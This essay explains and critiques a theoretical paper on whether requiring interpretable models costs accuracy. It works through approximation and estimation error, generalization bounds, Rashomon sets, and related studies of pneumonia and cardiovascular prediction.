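# What It Costs to Require Interpretable Models: The Analysis of Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy

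## How the paper models a demand for interpretability

Interpretable machine learning studies models whose workings a person can follow, such as a short checklist for estimating a patient's risk. A neural network with millions of numerical weights usually isn't interpretable. Hospitals, courts and lenders have reasons to require interpretable models, but a long-standing worry is that this requirement reduces accuracy.

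Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Shai Ben-David and Daniel M. Roy took up that worry in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, a 12-page theoretical paper posted on 26 October 2020 and revised two days later. Dziugaite was then at the Canadian company Element AI, Ben-David at the University of Waterloo, and Roy at the University of Toronto. The paper appears to have remained a preprint, since ServiceNow, which later bought Element AI, lists no journal or conference for it on its *Shai Ben-David* page.

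### The dispute in 2020

A chart from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, illustrates the worry. It plots families of learning methods by performance and explainability, with deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the explainable but less accurate end. In its 2016 call for research proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the agency described "an inherent tension" between performance and explainability.

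*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, similarly begins with the statement that "often a tradeoff must be made" between accuracy and intelligibility. Dziugaite and colleagues quote this without the "often", which makes the claim stronger. The background was a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers chose logistic regression, a weighted sum of patient features, for use on real patients. A rule-learning program had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, but acting on it could have killed people. The researchers could see and delete a bad rule like this one, but they could not tell which similar patterns a neural network had learned.

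In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) called it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability. Rudin pointed out that the DARPA chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. DARPA's own staff, Gunning and Aha, presented it only as a "notional graph" when they printed it in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019). In Rudin's experience, complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, and Rudin had not yet come across a high-stakes application that needed a black box.

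Rudin and Caruana and colleagues disagree less than the word "myth" suggests. Rudin denied that a trade-off must occur, while Caruana and colleagues claimed only that it often does. Their own results even tend to support Rudin. They built an additive model, a sum of curves that a doctor can inspect one at a time. On the pneumonia data it scored 0.857 on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. Random forests, which are much harder to interpret, scored 0.846. But the comparison left out the old neural networks, which had beaten logistic regression (0.843) by about 0.02 on the same data. That margin would put them roughly level with the additive model. Each side can keep adding examples like these without settling the question, and Dziugaite and colleagues wanted to state the conditions under which each side is right.

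### Classifiers and their errors

The paper studies supervised classification, which the pneumonia records illustrate. Each of 14,199 patients has 46 features, such as age, blood pressure and X-ray findings, and a label, either died or survived. A classifier is a rule that turns the features x into a predicted label h(x). The learner receives the records of 9,847 patients, the training sample S, and must pick a classifier from a hypothesis class H, the set of allowed classifiers, such as all decision trees over the 46 features.

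The risk of a classifier h, written R(h), is the probability that it mislabels a new patient from the same distribution as the training patients. Nobody can observe the risk directly, but the learner can compute the empirical risk, which is the share of the 9,847 training patients that h mislabels. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) chooses a classifier in H with the lowest empirical risk, in the hope that its true risk is low too.

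Risk is a narrow measure of quality. Because 10.86 percent of the patients in these records died, a classifier that predicts survival for everybody is wrong on only that share. A classifier that exploits the asthma pattern may well have lower risk than one that does not, since asthmatic patients in this distribution did survive more often. The harm comes when a hospital acts on the prediction and sends them home, because the patients then no longer come from the old distribution. The accuracy in the paper's analysis therefore leaves out the mistake that worried the pneumonia researchers.

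### Turning the demand into a subset

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy do not define interpretability. They saw the lack of an agreed definition as the obstacle to any formal study, and they went around it by modelling the act of enforcing interpretability. Suppose that somebody has judged every classifier in H and found it interpretable or not. The approved ones form a subset, H_I. Someone who makes no demand runs ERM over H; someone who insists on an interpretable model runs ERM over H_I, with the same training sample. The cost of the demand is the difference

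R(ERM over H_I) − R(ERM over H),

which can be positive, zero or negative, depending on how the restriction changes the different sources of error.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy leave open who judges interpretability and by what standard. H_I may vary with the audience, the task and the data distribution, so the models in H that count as interpretable for intensive-care doctors can differ from those that count as interpretable for patients. This fits Rudin's view that interpretability is domain-specific and has no all-purpose definition.

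Anyone drafting a requirement would benefit from writing down H_I. The paper's examples cover four kinds of demand. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Demand | Class H | What puts a classifier in H_I | Can the training sample influence H_I? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trees | Decision trees | At most four questions on any path | No |
| No hidden layer | Neural networks | Inputs feed the output directly, with no intermediate computations | No |
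| Sensible focus | Networks that highlight the image regions they rely on | Annotators find the highlighted regions sensible in 95 of 100 images | Yes, if the annotators look at training images |
| Simple stand-in | Any classifiers | Some linear rule with at most five non-zero weights gives the same label for 95 percent of patients | Yes, if the analyst measures agreement on training patients |

Requiring a small tree or a network without a hidden layer restricts the classifier's form, which anyone can check by inspection. The other two requirements depend on evidence about behaviour, and they admit classifiers that a strict reader would reject. Rudin shows an image classifier whose highlighted regions look essentially the same when explaining why a picture might show a Siberian husky as when explaining why it might show a flute. Annotators could approve of such regions and learn very little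 about the computation. The formalism does not restrict how the judge decides. Any classifier the judge approves is in H_I, so a careless judge produces a set that is interpretable in name only.

Most of learning theory treats a classifier as a function, so two formulas that always give the same answer count as one object. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy instead let H contain representations of classifiers, because two representations of the same function can differ in interpretability. For example, a doctor can read the rule "high risk if at least two of these three symptoms are present" as a sentence. A programmer can also encode it in a neural network with hundreds of weights that returns the same label for every possible patient. The two have identical risk, but only the sentence belongs in H_I. A demand for interpretability can therefore exclude an obscure version of a function while keeping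 a clear one. In that case it gives up no attainable accuracy, though it may still make a good classifier much harder to compute.

### What the model leaves out

The paper classifies each model as either interpretable or not, whereas Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to ones that satisfy a single light constraint, such as a risk score that must rise with one of the variables. A regulator can recover some of this spectrum by defining sets of trees of depth three, four and five, and comparing each set with H. This gives a curve with real units on the accuracy axis, which the DARPA chart lacked. The other axis still depends on someone's judgment that depth makes trees hard to read.

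The judge also has to assess each classifier as a whole, whereas many explanation methods work on one prediction at a time. A model may be easy to follow for most patients and baffling for a few, so the judge has to decide how many baffling cases would exclude it from H_I. The 95 percent figures in the table are thresholds of this kind.

The most technical restriction is that H_I must not depend on the training sample. It may depend on the distribution, here the kind of patients the hospital sees, but not on which 9,847 patients are in S. This is a normal condition in learning theory. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019) explain in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* that most guarantees about performance on new data assume the learner fixed the hypothesis set before receiving the sample, although engineers routinely break this rule.

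### When the judge has seen the training data

If H_I contains a single classifier that was fixed in advance, that classifier's empirical risk is an average over 9,847 independent patients. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, the chance that it differs from the true risk by more than 0.02 is below one in a thousand. This guarantee may not hold if the judge sees the sample before approving a classifier. The judge could then approve only the classifier that memorizes each training patient's outcome and predicts survival for everyone else. H_I would still have one member, but if the outcomes were coin flips, that classifier would have an empirical risk of zero and a risk of one half. The small size of H_I doesn't prevent this, because a different sample would have led the judge to a different classifier. The relevant set is the union of all the sets that the judge might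 have approved, and Foster and colleagues note that this union can be too rich for a bound over it to be informative.

Dziugaite and colleagues say that their conclusions don't follow if H_I depends on the sample in any way. But H_I still lies inside H, so a guarantee that holds for every member of H at once also holds for H_I, however the judge chose it. That guarantee can no longer be tightened on the grounds that H_I is smaller than H, and anyone arguing that interpretable models overfit less needs the tighter guarantee.

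This dependence is easy to avoid when the judge can use other data. If annotators work from a separate batch of images, for example, H_I is independent of S and the original analysis applies unchanged. Where that is impossible, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy point to work by Foster and colleagues and suggest modifying explanation methods to make them "stable".

Stability here has an exact meaning. Swap one training example for another, so that S becomes S′. A family of sets is β-stable if every classifier in the set for S has a counterpart in the set for S′ whose loss differs by at most β on every possible example. Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the set for S then satisfies

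R(h) ≤ empirical risk + 2·(complexity) + (1 + 2βm)·√(log(1/δ) / 2m),

where m is the sample size and the complexity term measures how well the sets can fit random labels. With the 9,847 pneumonia patients and 95 percent confidence, the last term is about 0.04 if β is 1/m. If β is 0.01 it is about 2.4, and a bound above 1 on an error rate is worthless. The judge's verdicts must therefore hardly react to any one patient.

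The condition is stricter than it looks for the classifiers in Dziugaite and colleagues' paper. Their loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, so two losses that differ by less than 1 are equal. Any β below 1 therefore requires the counterpart to match the original classifier's label on every input, and the set of functions cannot change with the sample. The theorem is useful only for models with graded scores and a smoother loss.

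Foster and colleagues treat a case that resembles the "simple stand-in" demand. In distillation, an engineer trains a complex model and then picks a simpler one that stays close to it. They show that the resulting sets of simple models are stable if the complex model changes only slightly when one training example changes. However, their proof adds the change in the complex model to the simple model and works only if the result stays in the simple class, which is generally not true for short trees or five-weight linear rules.

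Later research has mostly studied sets of the parameter values that a training algorithm passes through. It aims to explain why large neural networks generalize, and it does not involve a human judge. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) review this literature in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) introduced a version of stability in which the two samples may differ in J examples, with the older theories of single algorithms and of fixed sets as the two extremes. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) relates that version to the notion of Foster and colleagues.

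*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to what a regulator would need. Annotators look at k randomly drawn inputs and state what an acceptable explanation would be for each, for example that the model should ignore a certain part of the image. The learner then minimizes empirical risk among models whose average violation on those k inputs is at most τ. A low average on the checked inputs implies a low average on new ones, up to a slack that shrinks as k grows. With 1,000 inputs and 95 percent confidence, one part of that slack is about 0.05; the other depends on how varied the possible violations are and can be large. The annotators' inputs are separate from the labelled sample, so the framework does not cover a judge who has seen the training data. It also needs a constraint that makes sense on inputs nobody has annotated, and Pukdee and colleagues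 warn that an arbitrary constraint may not carry over.

### Would any subset do?

The comparison between H and H_I does not depend on what "interpretable" means. Every general result in the paper would still hold if H_I were the set of networks with a prime number of weights, so it is fair to ask whether Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy have said anything about interpretability.

Their reply is to model how a judgment about interpretability is enforced and leave its content to whoever makes it. Whatever the reasons behind it, a demand for interpretability restricts the learner's choice to a subset, H_I, and treating it this way lets them separate the factors that affect the error. This generality is convenient for a regulator because the results hold under every definition that the parties might argue over. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a study of trade-offs in machine learning, borrows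 the device to set aside disagreements about what interpretability is. But because the theory is so general, it can't show on its own whether requiring interpretable models tends to raise the error a little or a lot, which depends on the particular H_I and the particular data.

I think the reply works for the paper's question, but it leaves out one difference between interpretable models and models with a prime number of weights.

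Analysts can read an interpretable model and use what they find to repair the data. Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came after the team interpreted its results, corrected the records and trained again. A comparison that gives H and H_I the same training sample does not capture such gains.

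## Working out whether the demand raises or lowers error

To find out whether a demand for interpretability costs accuracy, Dziugaite and colleagues split the risk of a learned classifier into two parts. The approximation error, written R*(H), is the lowest risk that any classifier in H achieves. The estimation error is the extra risk that arises because the learner had only m training examples to go by and may have picked something worse than the best:

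R(ERM over H) = R*(H) + [R(ERM over H) − R*(H)].

Suppose the best classifier in H mislabels 10 percent of new patients and ERM picks one that mislabels 18 percent. The approximation error is 0.10 and the estimation error is 0.08. Records from more patients can reduce the estimation error but not the approximation error.

Restricting the learner to H_I never lowers the approximation error. Every classifier in H_I also belongs to H, so the lowest risk in H is at most the lowest risk in H_I:

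R*(H) ≤ R*(H_I).

The two errors are equal when H_I contains a best classifier, or a readable version of it. The argument relies only on H_I being a subset, so it holds for every distribution of patients.

### How far ERM can fall short

Estimation error takes more work. Let ĥ be the classifier that ERM picks, h* the best classifier in H, and R̂ the empirical risk. Adding and subtracting the two empirical risks gives

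R(ĥ) − R(h*) = [R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ)] + [R̂(ĥ) − R̂(h*)] + [R̂(h*) − R(h*)].

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because ERM chose ĥ for having the lowest empirical risk. Each outer bracket is at most the generalization error of one classifier, meaning the gap between its risk and its empirical risk. If G(H) stands for the largest such gap in the class on this sample, then

estimation error ≤ 2·G(H).

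The factor of two arises because the training sample can make the best classifier look worse than it is and another look better. If G(H) is 0.03, a best classifier with a risk of 0.10 and another with a risk of 0.16 may both have an error of 0.13 on the training sample. ERM may then pick the second, whose risk is 0.06 higher.

A small G(H) also makes the training error a fair guide to the true risk, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, calls a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee. If short trees have a small G and the best one mislabels a fifth of the training patients, the hospital has learned that short trees are a poor class for this task.

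G(H) depends on how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a classifier for every possible way of labelling them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Rules of the form "high risk if older than t" can label any single patient either way, but they can't mark one patient as high risk without also marking every older patient, so their VC dimension is 1. Straight lines on a chart of two features have a VC dimension of 3.

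With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples,

G(H) ≤ constant × √((VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / m).

Quadrupling the data therefore halves the bound. H shatters every set that H_I shatters, so the VC dimension of H_I is no larger than that of H. But it need not be much smaller, and having readable members does not in itself reduce it. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, point out that the sine curves sin(αx) have one parameter but infinite VC dimension, and that a class of low capacity can consist entirely of complicated models.

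A rough calculation for the pneumonia records from the 2015 study shows the size of such guarantees. Suppose all 46 features were yes/no questions. A tree with at most four questions on any path has at most 15 questions and 16 answers, so there are at most 46¹⁵ × 2¹⁶ such trees. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each tree and adding up the chances of failure gives G ≤ 0.061 for 9,847 patients at 95 percent confidence. The risk of the tree chosen by ERM is then within about 0.12 of the risk of the best short tree. Since predicting survival for everybody has a risk of only about 0.11, this guarantee is too loose to help a hospital choose a model, even among trees short enough for a doctor to read quickly.

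### The test and its cases

Subtracting the two risks gives the test:

change in risk = [R*(H_I) − R*(H)] + [estimation error over H_I − estimation error over H].

The demand for interpretability never lowers approximation error, but it usually lowers estimation error, because a smaller class has fewer models that fit the sample well by chance. The demand lowers risk when estimation error falls by more than approximation error rises.

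When m is far larger than the VC dimension of H, both estimation errors are close to zero, so the demand can barely reduce estimation error. It then raises total error by about the approximation gap. This increase is small if H_I contains a classifier nearly as good as the best in H, which fits Rudin's experience with structured data. If every interpretable classifier is clearly worse, the increase is larger, and collecting more data won't reduce it.

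When data is scarce, the larger class may have a large estimation error that the smaller class avoids. The demand then acts as regularization, restricting the learner so that it fits less of the noise. If the approximation gap is modest, the risk can stay the same or fall.

How much data is enough depends on the distribution as well as the class. A class of deep trees might shatter thousands of imaginable patients, but if the hospital's real patients fall into 20 recurring profiles, only the labels of those profiles matter, and a few thousand records are plenty. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore allow for a capacity that depends on the distribution and may be far below the VC dimension.

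They also give a parallel split into the empirical risk of the learned classifier and its generalization error. Moving to H_I can only raise the lowest empirical risk, but it may reduce the generalization error by more than that increase. An advantage of this split is that anyone can calculate the empirical risk from the training data. It can also include a third term, the optimization error, for algorithms that fail to reach the lowest empirical risk.

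### An illustrative example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best risk is 0.10 in H and 0.13 in H_I. With 500 training examples, the estimation errors are 0.08 and 0.02 respectively, and both shrink in proportion to 1/√m.

| Training examples | Risk over H | Risk over H_I | Effect of the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18 | 0.13 + 0.02 = 0.15 | Lowers risk by 0.03 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 | 0.13 + 0.01 = 0.14 | None |
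| 50,000 | 0.10 + 0.008 = 0.108 | 0.13 + 0.002 = 0.132 | Raises risk by 0.024 |

A small clinic and a national health service could compare the same two classes on the same kind of patient and correctly reach opposite conclusions, because they have different amounts of data. The break-even point is also sensitive to the approximation gap. Halving the gap from 0.03 to 0.015 raises the break-even point from 2,000 examples to 8,000, while doubling the gap to 0.06 lowers it to 500.

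The 1/√m rate is guaranteed even for the worst distribution at each sample size, but a hospital faces only one distribution, and its error may fall faster. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, prove that for any finite class, some learner has an estimation error that eventually shrinks exponentially on every fixed distribution. For ERM, *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) establishes three possible rates: exponential, faster than 1/√m, or arbitrarily slow. How fast an exponential rate is depends on the distribution, and it can be very slow when the second-best classifier is almost as good as the best. In the example, a faster decline for H would bring the break-even point below 2,000, but no general theorem can determine that point for a particular hospital.

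### When the larger class learns faster

Shrinking the class can also raise the estimation error. Suppose there are three classifiers and 1,000 training examples. Classifier A is never wrong, B has a risk of 0.20 and C has a risk of 0.21. ERM over all three picks A practically every time, because B or C would have to label all 1,000 examples correctly just to tie with A. ERM's estimation error is therefore essentially zero.

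Now suppose that only B and C are interpretable. B will make about 200 training errors and C about 210, but chance shifts each count by about 13. If their mistakes are unrelated, ERM picks C more than a quarter of the time, and the estimation error averages about 0.003. The demand has raised the approximation error from 0 to 0.20 and made it slightly harder to find the best available classifier.

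Learning theorists call this the difference between fast and slow rates. If C is the capacity of H and C_I that of H_I, the usual bounds shrink as √(C/m) and √(C_I/m). If H contains a near-perfect classifier, its bound may shrink as C/m instead. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy warn that when H_I contains no such classifier, losing the fast rate may outweigh the gain from lower capacity. (Their sentence prints H_I for both classes, but the one with near-zero approximation error must be H.) For example, if C = 100, C_I = 25 and m = 10,000, then ignoring constants, the bound is 100/10,000 = 0.01 for H at the fast rate and √(25/10,000) = 0.05 for H_I at the slow rate, which is five times as large even though H_I has a quarter of the capacity.

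These figures treat fast and slow as a switch. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, state a bound that moves smoothly between them. If τ is the best risk in the class and d its VC dimension, ERM's estimation error is at most of the order of

√(τ·(d·ln(1/τ) + ln(1/δ)) / m) + (d·ln(m/d) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The square root disappears when τ is zero. Suppose the best interpretable classifier has a risk of 0.05 and the capacities are still 100 and 25. Without constants and the δ terms, the bound at 10,000 examples is about 0.046 for H and 0.034 for H_I, so H loses its fivefold advantage. At a million examples H has the smaller bound, as Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy describe, at about 0.0009 against 0.0022 for H_I. The fast-rate argument is right about very large samples, but 0.01 against 0.05 exaggerates the effect at 10,000. In both calculations the approximation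 error of 0.05 hurts H_I much more than any difference in rates.

### Where the bounds stop being informative

Most of this reasoning about estimation error compares upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error. For example, the bounds could be 0.5 for H and 0.2 for H_I while the actual errors are 0.01 and 0.03. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy acknowledge that a learned classifier may generalize much better than the worst member of its class, which is a serious qualification for large neural networks.

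Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, note that a network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of weights, so a VC bound on the error rate stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until there are about as many examples as weights. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with 72 units in its first hidden layer is already large enough to make the bound uninformative. They did better with a PAC-Bayes bound, which depends on how far training moves a probability distribution over networks away from one fixed in advance. For networks with randomly perturbed weights, on a two-class version of MNIST, they obtained upper bounds of 16 to 22 percent on the error rate. The error measured on held-out images was about 3 percent.

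Progress since then has been limited. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) computed error bounds for an image classifier with a test error of 5.8 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. A bound based on the size of the network's weights was about 4 × 10²¹ percent. The better versions of their own method gave bounds of 17 to 35 percent, so even the lowest was about three times the test error.

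The looseness is partly a matter of principle, because large networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this benign interpolation and argue briefly that a bound on G(H) cannot explain it. Suppose chance decides enough outcomes that even the best possible classifier has a risk of 0.05. A network that fits every training patient has an empirical risk of zero and a risk of at least 0.05, so its generalization error is at least 0.05 however many patients there are. The bound on its estimation error, 2·G(H), is therefore always at least 0.10, although the actual estimation error might be close to zero.

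*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) gives an extreme example. Each input is a string of, say, 40 zeros and ones, and the label depends on whether more than half are ones. The learner labels every string correctly except the exact opposites of its training strings, which it mislabels unless they are also in the training set. After 1,000 examples, it makes no training errors and its risk is below one in a billion. But if it had trained on the opposites of those 1,000 strings, it would have produced a classifier that is almost certainly wrong on every string in the actual sample. That classifier is in the same class, so the worst-case generalization error is nearly 1 even though the learner is nearly perfect.

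Negrea and colleagues still found a use for such bounds. They replaced the learner with a surrogate that discards part of each training string and fills it in at random. The surrogate has nearly the same risk as the original learner, but its class has a small worst-case gap, so a bound for the surrogate also gives one for the original learner. In the example, discarding 20 of the 40 digits gives a bound of about 0.007 on the learner's expected generalization error. The difficulty is finding a suitable surrogate for a real network.

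### Which conclusions survive

The results that follow from H_I being a subset of H still hold. Requiring interpretability cannot lower the approximation error or the lowest empirical risk, nor can it raise the VC dimension or the worst-case gap. The test for the net change in risk also holds, because it is an identity. The bound of twice the worst-case generalization error is still valid, even where it is too large to be useful. Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly argue that benign interpolation does not contradict classical theory as a whole, because the theory's conditions for a guarantee are not met.

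The case analysis is weaker because the VC dimension doesn't always show which case applies. The conclusion for ample data holds when examples far outnumber the capacity of H, as they can for short trees or linear rules. For a network with millions of weights trained on data from 9,847 patients, the VC dimension gives no reason to think the data are ample. It doesn't show that they are scarce in the relevant sense either, since the network may still generalize well.

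Experiments by Belkin and others, described by Sterkenburg and colleagues, cast the most doubt on the advice that a constraint helps when data are scarce. That advice assumes that estimation error grows with capacity. But in the experiments, test error fell as the class grew, rose until the models could just fit the training data, and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Someone who replaces a huge network with a much smaller class could therefore end up near the peak, with both higher approximation error and higher estimation error. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy say only that a constraint may help when data are scarce. That claim still holds, but the theory doesn't justify a regulator in assuming that a constraint *will* help.

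Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual model to good generalization in the way that the capacity of a class is linked. In *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy give a new proof that randomly chosen networks which nearly fit the training data generalize, provided that some small "teacher" network has a risk close to the best possible. This suggests that large and small networks should both do well when such a teacher exists. If the teacher is small enough to count as interpretable, the approximation gap is small too, and requiring interpretability would change the error little in either direction. However, a small network can still be hard to read.

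Where capacity bounds fail, we can still bound how much the demand for interpretability raises error. If two classifiers give a patient the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so their risks can differ by at most the share of patients on whom they disagree. Bazinet and colleagues turn this into a guarantee that needs only unlabelled data kept out of training. Suppose a short tree and a large network disagree on 200 of 10,000 held-out patients. Then, with 95 percent confidence, the tree's risk exceeds the network's by less than 2.3 percentage points, whatever the VC dimension of either class.

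## Checking that an accurate interpretable model exists and can be found

A hospital can compare a short tree with a large network only if it has the short tree. It first needs to know whether H_I contains an accurate model and whether an algorithm can find one in a reasonable time. Such a model may exist even if no algorithm can find it that quickly.

### When a shallow tree is enough

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) measure interpretability by the depth of a decision tree instead of treating it as a yes-or-no property. They start with a target classifier c, such as a trained neural network, and a set of simple yes/no questions that a tree may ask. They then work out how deep a tree must be to agree with c on all but at most a fraction ε of inputs. If ε = 0.02, the tree's risk is at most 0.02 higher than that of c.

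If the set of questions has a finite VC dimension, exactly one of three cases holds for each target. Bressan and colleagues illustrate the cases with a ball of radius 1, which is a disc in two dimensions. For example, each patient could be a point on a chart of two measurements, where c labels points inside the disc healthy and points outside it ill.

- **No tree comes close.** Suppose the tree may ask only about the horizontal measurement. A patient at the centre of the disc and another directly above the disc have the same horizontal value, so every tree gives them the same label. If half of all patients are at each of these points, every tree is wrong about half of them, however deep it is.
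- **Trees come close, but without a limit on depth.** Suppose the tree may ask on which side of any straight line a patient lies. For every distribution of patients, some tree then follows the circle as closely as anyone likes. But if almost all patients lie in a thin ring around the circle, the tree needs many short segments to separate them, and a thinner ring calls for more. No limit that depends only on ε works for every distribution.
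- **A fixed depth is enough.** Suppose there are no patients in a narrow band just outside the disc. A polygon drawn through the band then separates healthy from ill without any mistakes. If the band is a tenth of the radius wide, an octagon fits, so a tree with eight questions will do. If it is a hundredth, the polygon needs 23 sides. The number doesn't depend on where else the patients are or on how small ε is.

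Bressan and colleagues prove that there are no cases in between, such as a target whose trees must grow slowly as ε shrinks. Suppose that, for some depth d and margin γ, every distribution has a tree of depth d that beats a coin toss by γ. Then a majority vote over a fixed number of such trees is enough for any accuracy, and stacking the trees, each below the leaves of the last, turns the vote into one tree of fixed depth. If no depth beats a coin toss by that margin on every distribution, then for any proposed limit on depth, they can mix the distributions where trees fail into one that requires deeper trees.

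A fixed depth can still be very large. For any set of questions, Bressan and colleagues bound the depth by (d/2γ²)·log(1/2ε). If trees of depth 3 always beat a coin toss by 0.1, the bound for ε = 0.05 is more than 300 questions on a path, too many for a doctor to read. Their theorem can therefore rule out a good tree, but a favourable result doesn't show that a readable one exists. They also do not address how much data or computing it takes to find the tree.

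### Counting the good models

A hospital has only one distribution of patients, so it may learn more from its own data than from a theorem about all distributions. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, study how many good models the data allow. The Rashomon set contains the models in a class whose empirical risk is within a chosen margin of the lowest. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class in this set, so if 1,000 of 100,000 models are within the margin, the ratio is 1 percent.

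If the simple models were a random selection from the class, a larger ratio would make it more likely that one of them is good. Semenova and colleagues consider a class of 100,000 models with a ratio of 1 percent. They calculate that 526 randomly chosen models are enough for a 99 percent probability that the lowest empirical risk among them is close to the lowest true risk in the whole class. With a ratio of 0.1 percent, 5,156 models are needed.

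People don't choose interpretable models at random, so another theorem uses two different conditions. The loss must be smooth, meaning that similar models have similar losses, and every good complex model must have a simple model close to it. Under these conditions, a Rashomon set large enough to hold many separate clusters of similar models contains at least one simple model for each cluster.

Either condition can fail. Rules that use only a patient's age, for example, may all be far from the good models. The 0-or-1 loss in Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis isn't smooth, so this result, like the stability theorem of Foster and colleagues, is more useful for models with graded scores.

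The measured ratios also make the random-selection argument hard to apply. Semenova and colleagues sampled trees of depth seven on 38 datasets, with a margin of five percentage points. The ratios they call large were around 10⁻³⁷ percent, or one tree in 10³⁹. There are only about 10³⁰ four-question trees in the earlier pneumonia calculation. A random selection of that size would almost certainly miss such a rare set, so if short trees do well on real data, it is because they are far from a random selection.

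Because the ratio is laborious to estimate, Semenova and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, running several standard methods and checking whether they perform alike. They used logistic regression, single decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. Whenever the ratio was large, the accuracies of the five methods were within about five percentage points of each other. However, on some datasets the methods also performed alike when the measured ratio was small.

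Similar scores are therefore a reason to search for an interpretable model, but they don't prove that one exists. The methods may all have found nearly the same function, so Semenova and colleagues suggest checking how often the methods' predictions differ. A margin of five points is also wide when the outcome is rare. Predicting survival for every pneumonia patient is wrong 10.86 percent of the time, so this useless classifier would count as good unless some model had an error below 5.86 percent. The rule is most convincing when one of the methods is interpretable, because the hospital has then already found an interpretable model that scores about as well as the others.

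### Why noisy data may help

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, offer a reason why simple models so often do well on medical and criminal-justice records. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise in the labels makes a classifier's loss more variable. If a classifier has a risk of 0.10 and chance flips 20 percent of the labels, its risk rises to 0.26 and the variance of its loss from 0.09 to about 0.19.
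2. More variable losses make performance on the training data a poorer guide to performance on new data.
3. Analysts notice this when they test their models on held-out data, and they switch to a simpler class.
4. The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio, because making a class more complex adds bad models faster than good ones.

The last step held on all 19 datasets examined. But a model counts as "good" if it is close to the best model in its own class, so a larger share of good models in a small class doesn't show that the small class is as good as the large one. Showing that requires the held-out test in the third step.

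More directly, randomly flipping a share ρ of the labels multiplies the difference in risk between any two classifiers by 1 − 2ρ. With 20 percent of labels flipped, a gap of five percentage points becomes three, so more models fall within a fixed margin of the best. Semenova and colleagues added noise to the labels in 12 datasets and found that the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large ratios is mostly experimental.

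Whether the smaller gap is good news depends on where the noise comes from. If patients' outcomes are partly random, the complex model is only three points better at predicting them. If clerks recorded some outcomes wrongly, the complex model is still five points better at predicting patients' actual outcomes, but the recording errors reduce the measured gap to three.

### Ten classifiers on one health survey

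*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, September 2026) is a good example of different methods performing alike. The study used 442,067 people's answers to a US health survey to predict who had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack. It compared ten classifiers, from logistic regression to large pretrained models for tabular data. Its interpretable "glass-box" model was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model of the kind used in the pneumonia study.

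They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the same measure as the AUC in the pneumonia study. Here it is the chance that a model ranks a random person who had a heart attack above a random person who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

With all 39 features, every model scored between 0.8905 and 0.8933. But two of the features, a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary disease and a chest CT scan, leaked the answer because they often result from heart disease that doctors have already found. Without them, every model's score fell by about 0.05, to between 0.8395 and 0.8440. That drop was more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models. The glass-box model scored 0.8430, 0.001 below the best.

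The models learned from about 265,000 records, so estimation error should be small for most of them, and the narrow range suggests that the approximation gap is small too. Despite this agreement, the ten models did not all learn the same function. The glass-box model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with those of the tree-based methods, but only 0.83 with those of the pretrained models.

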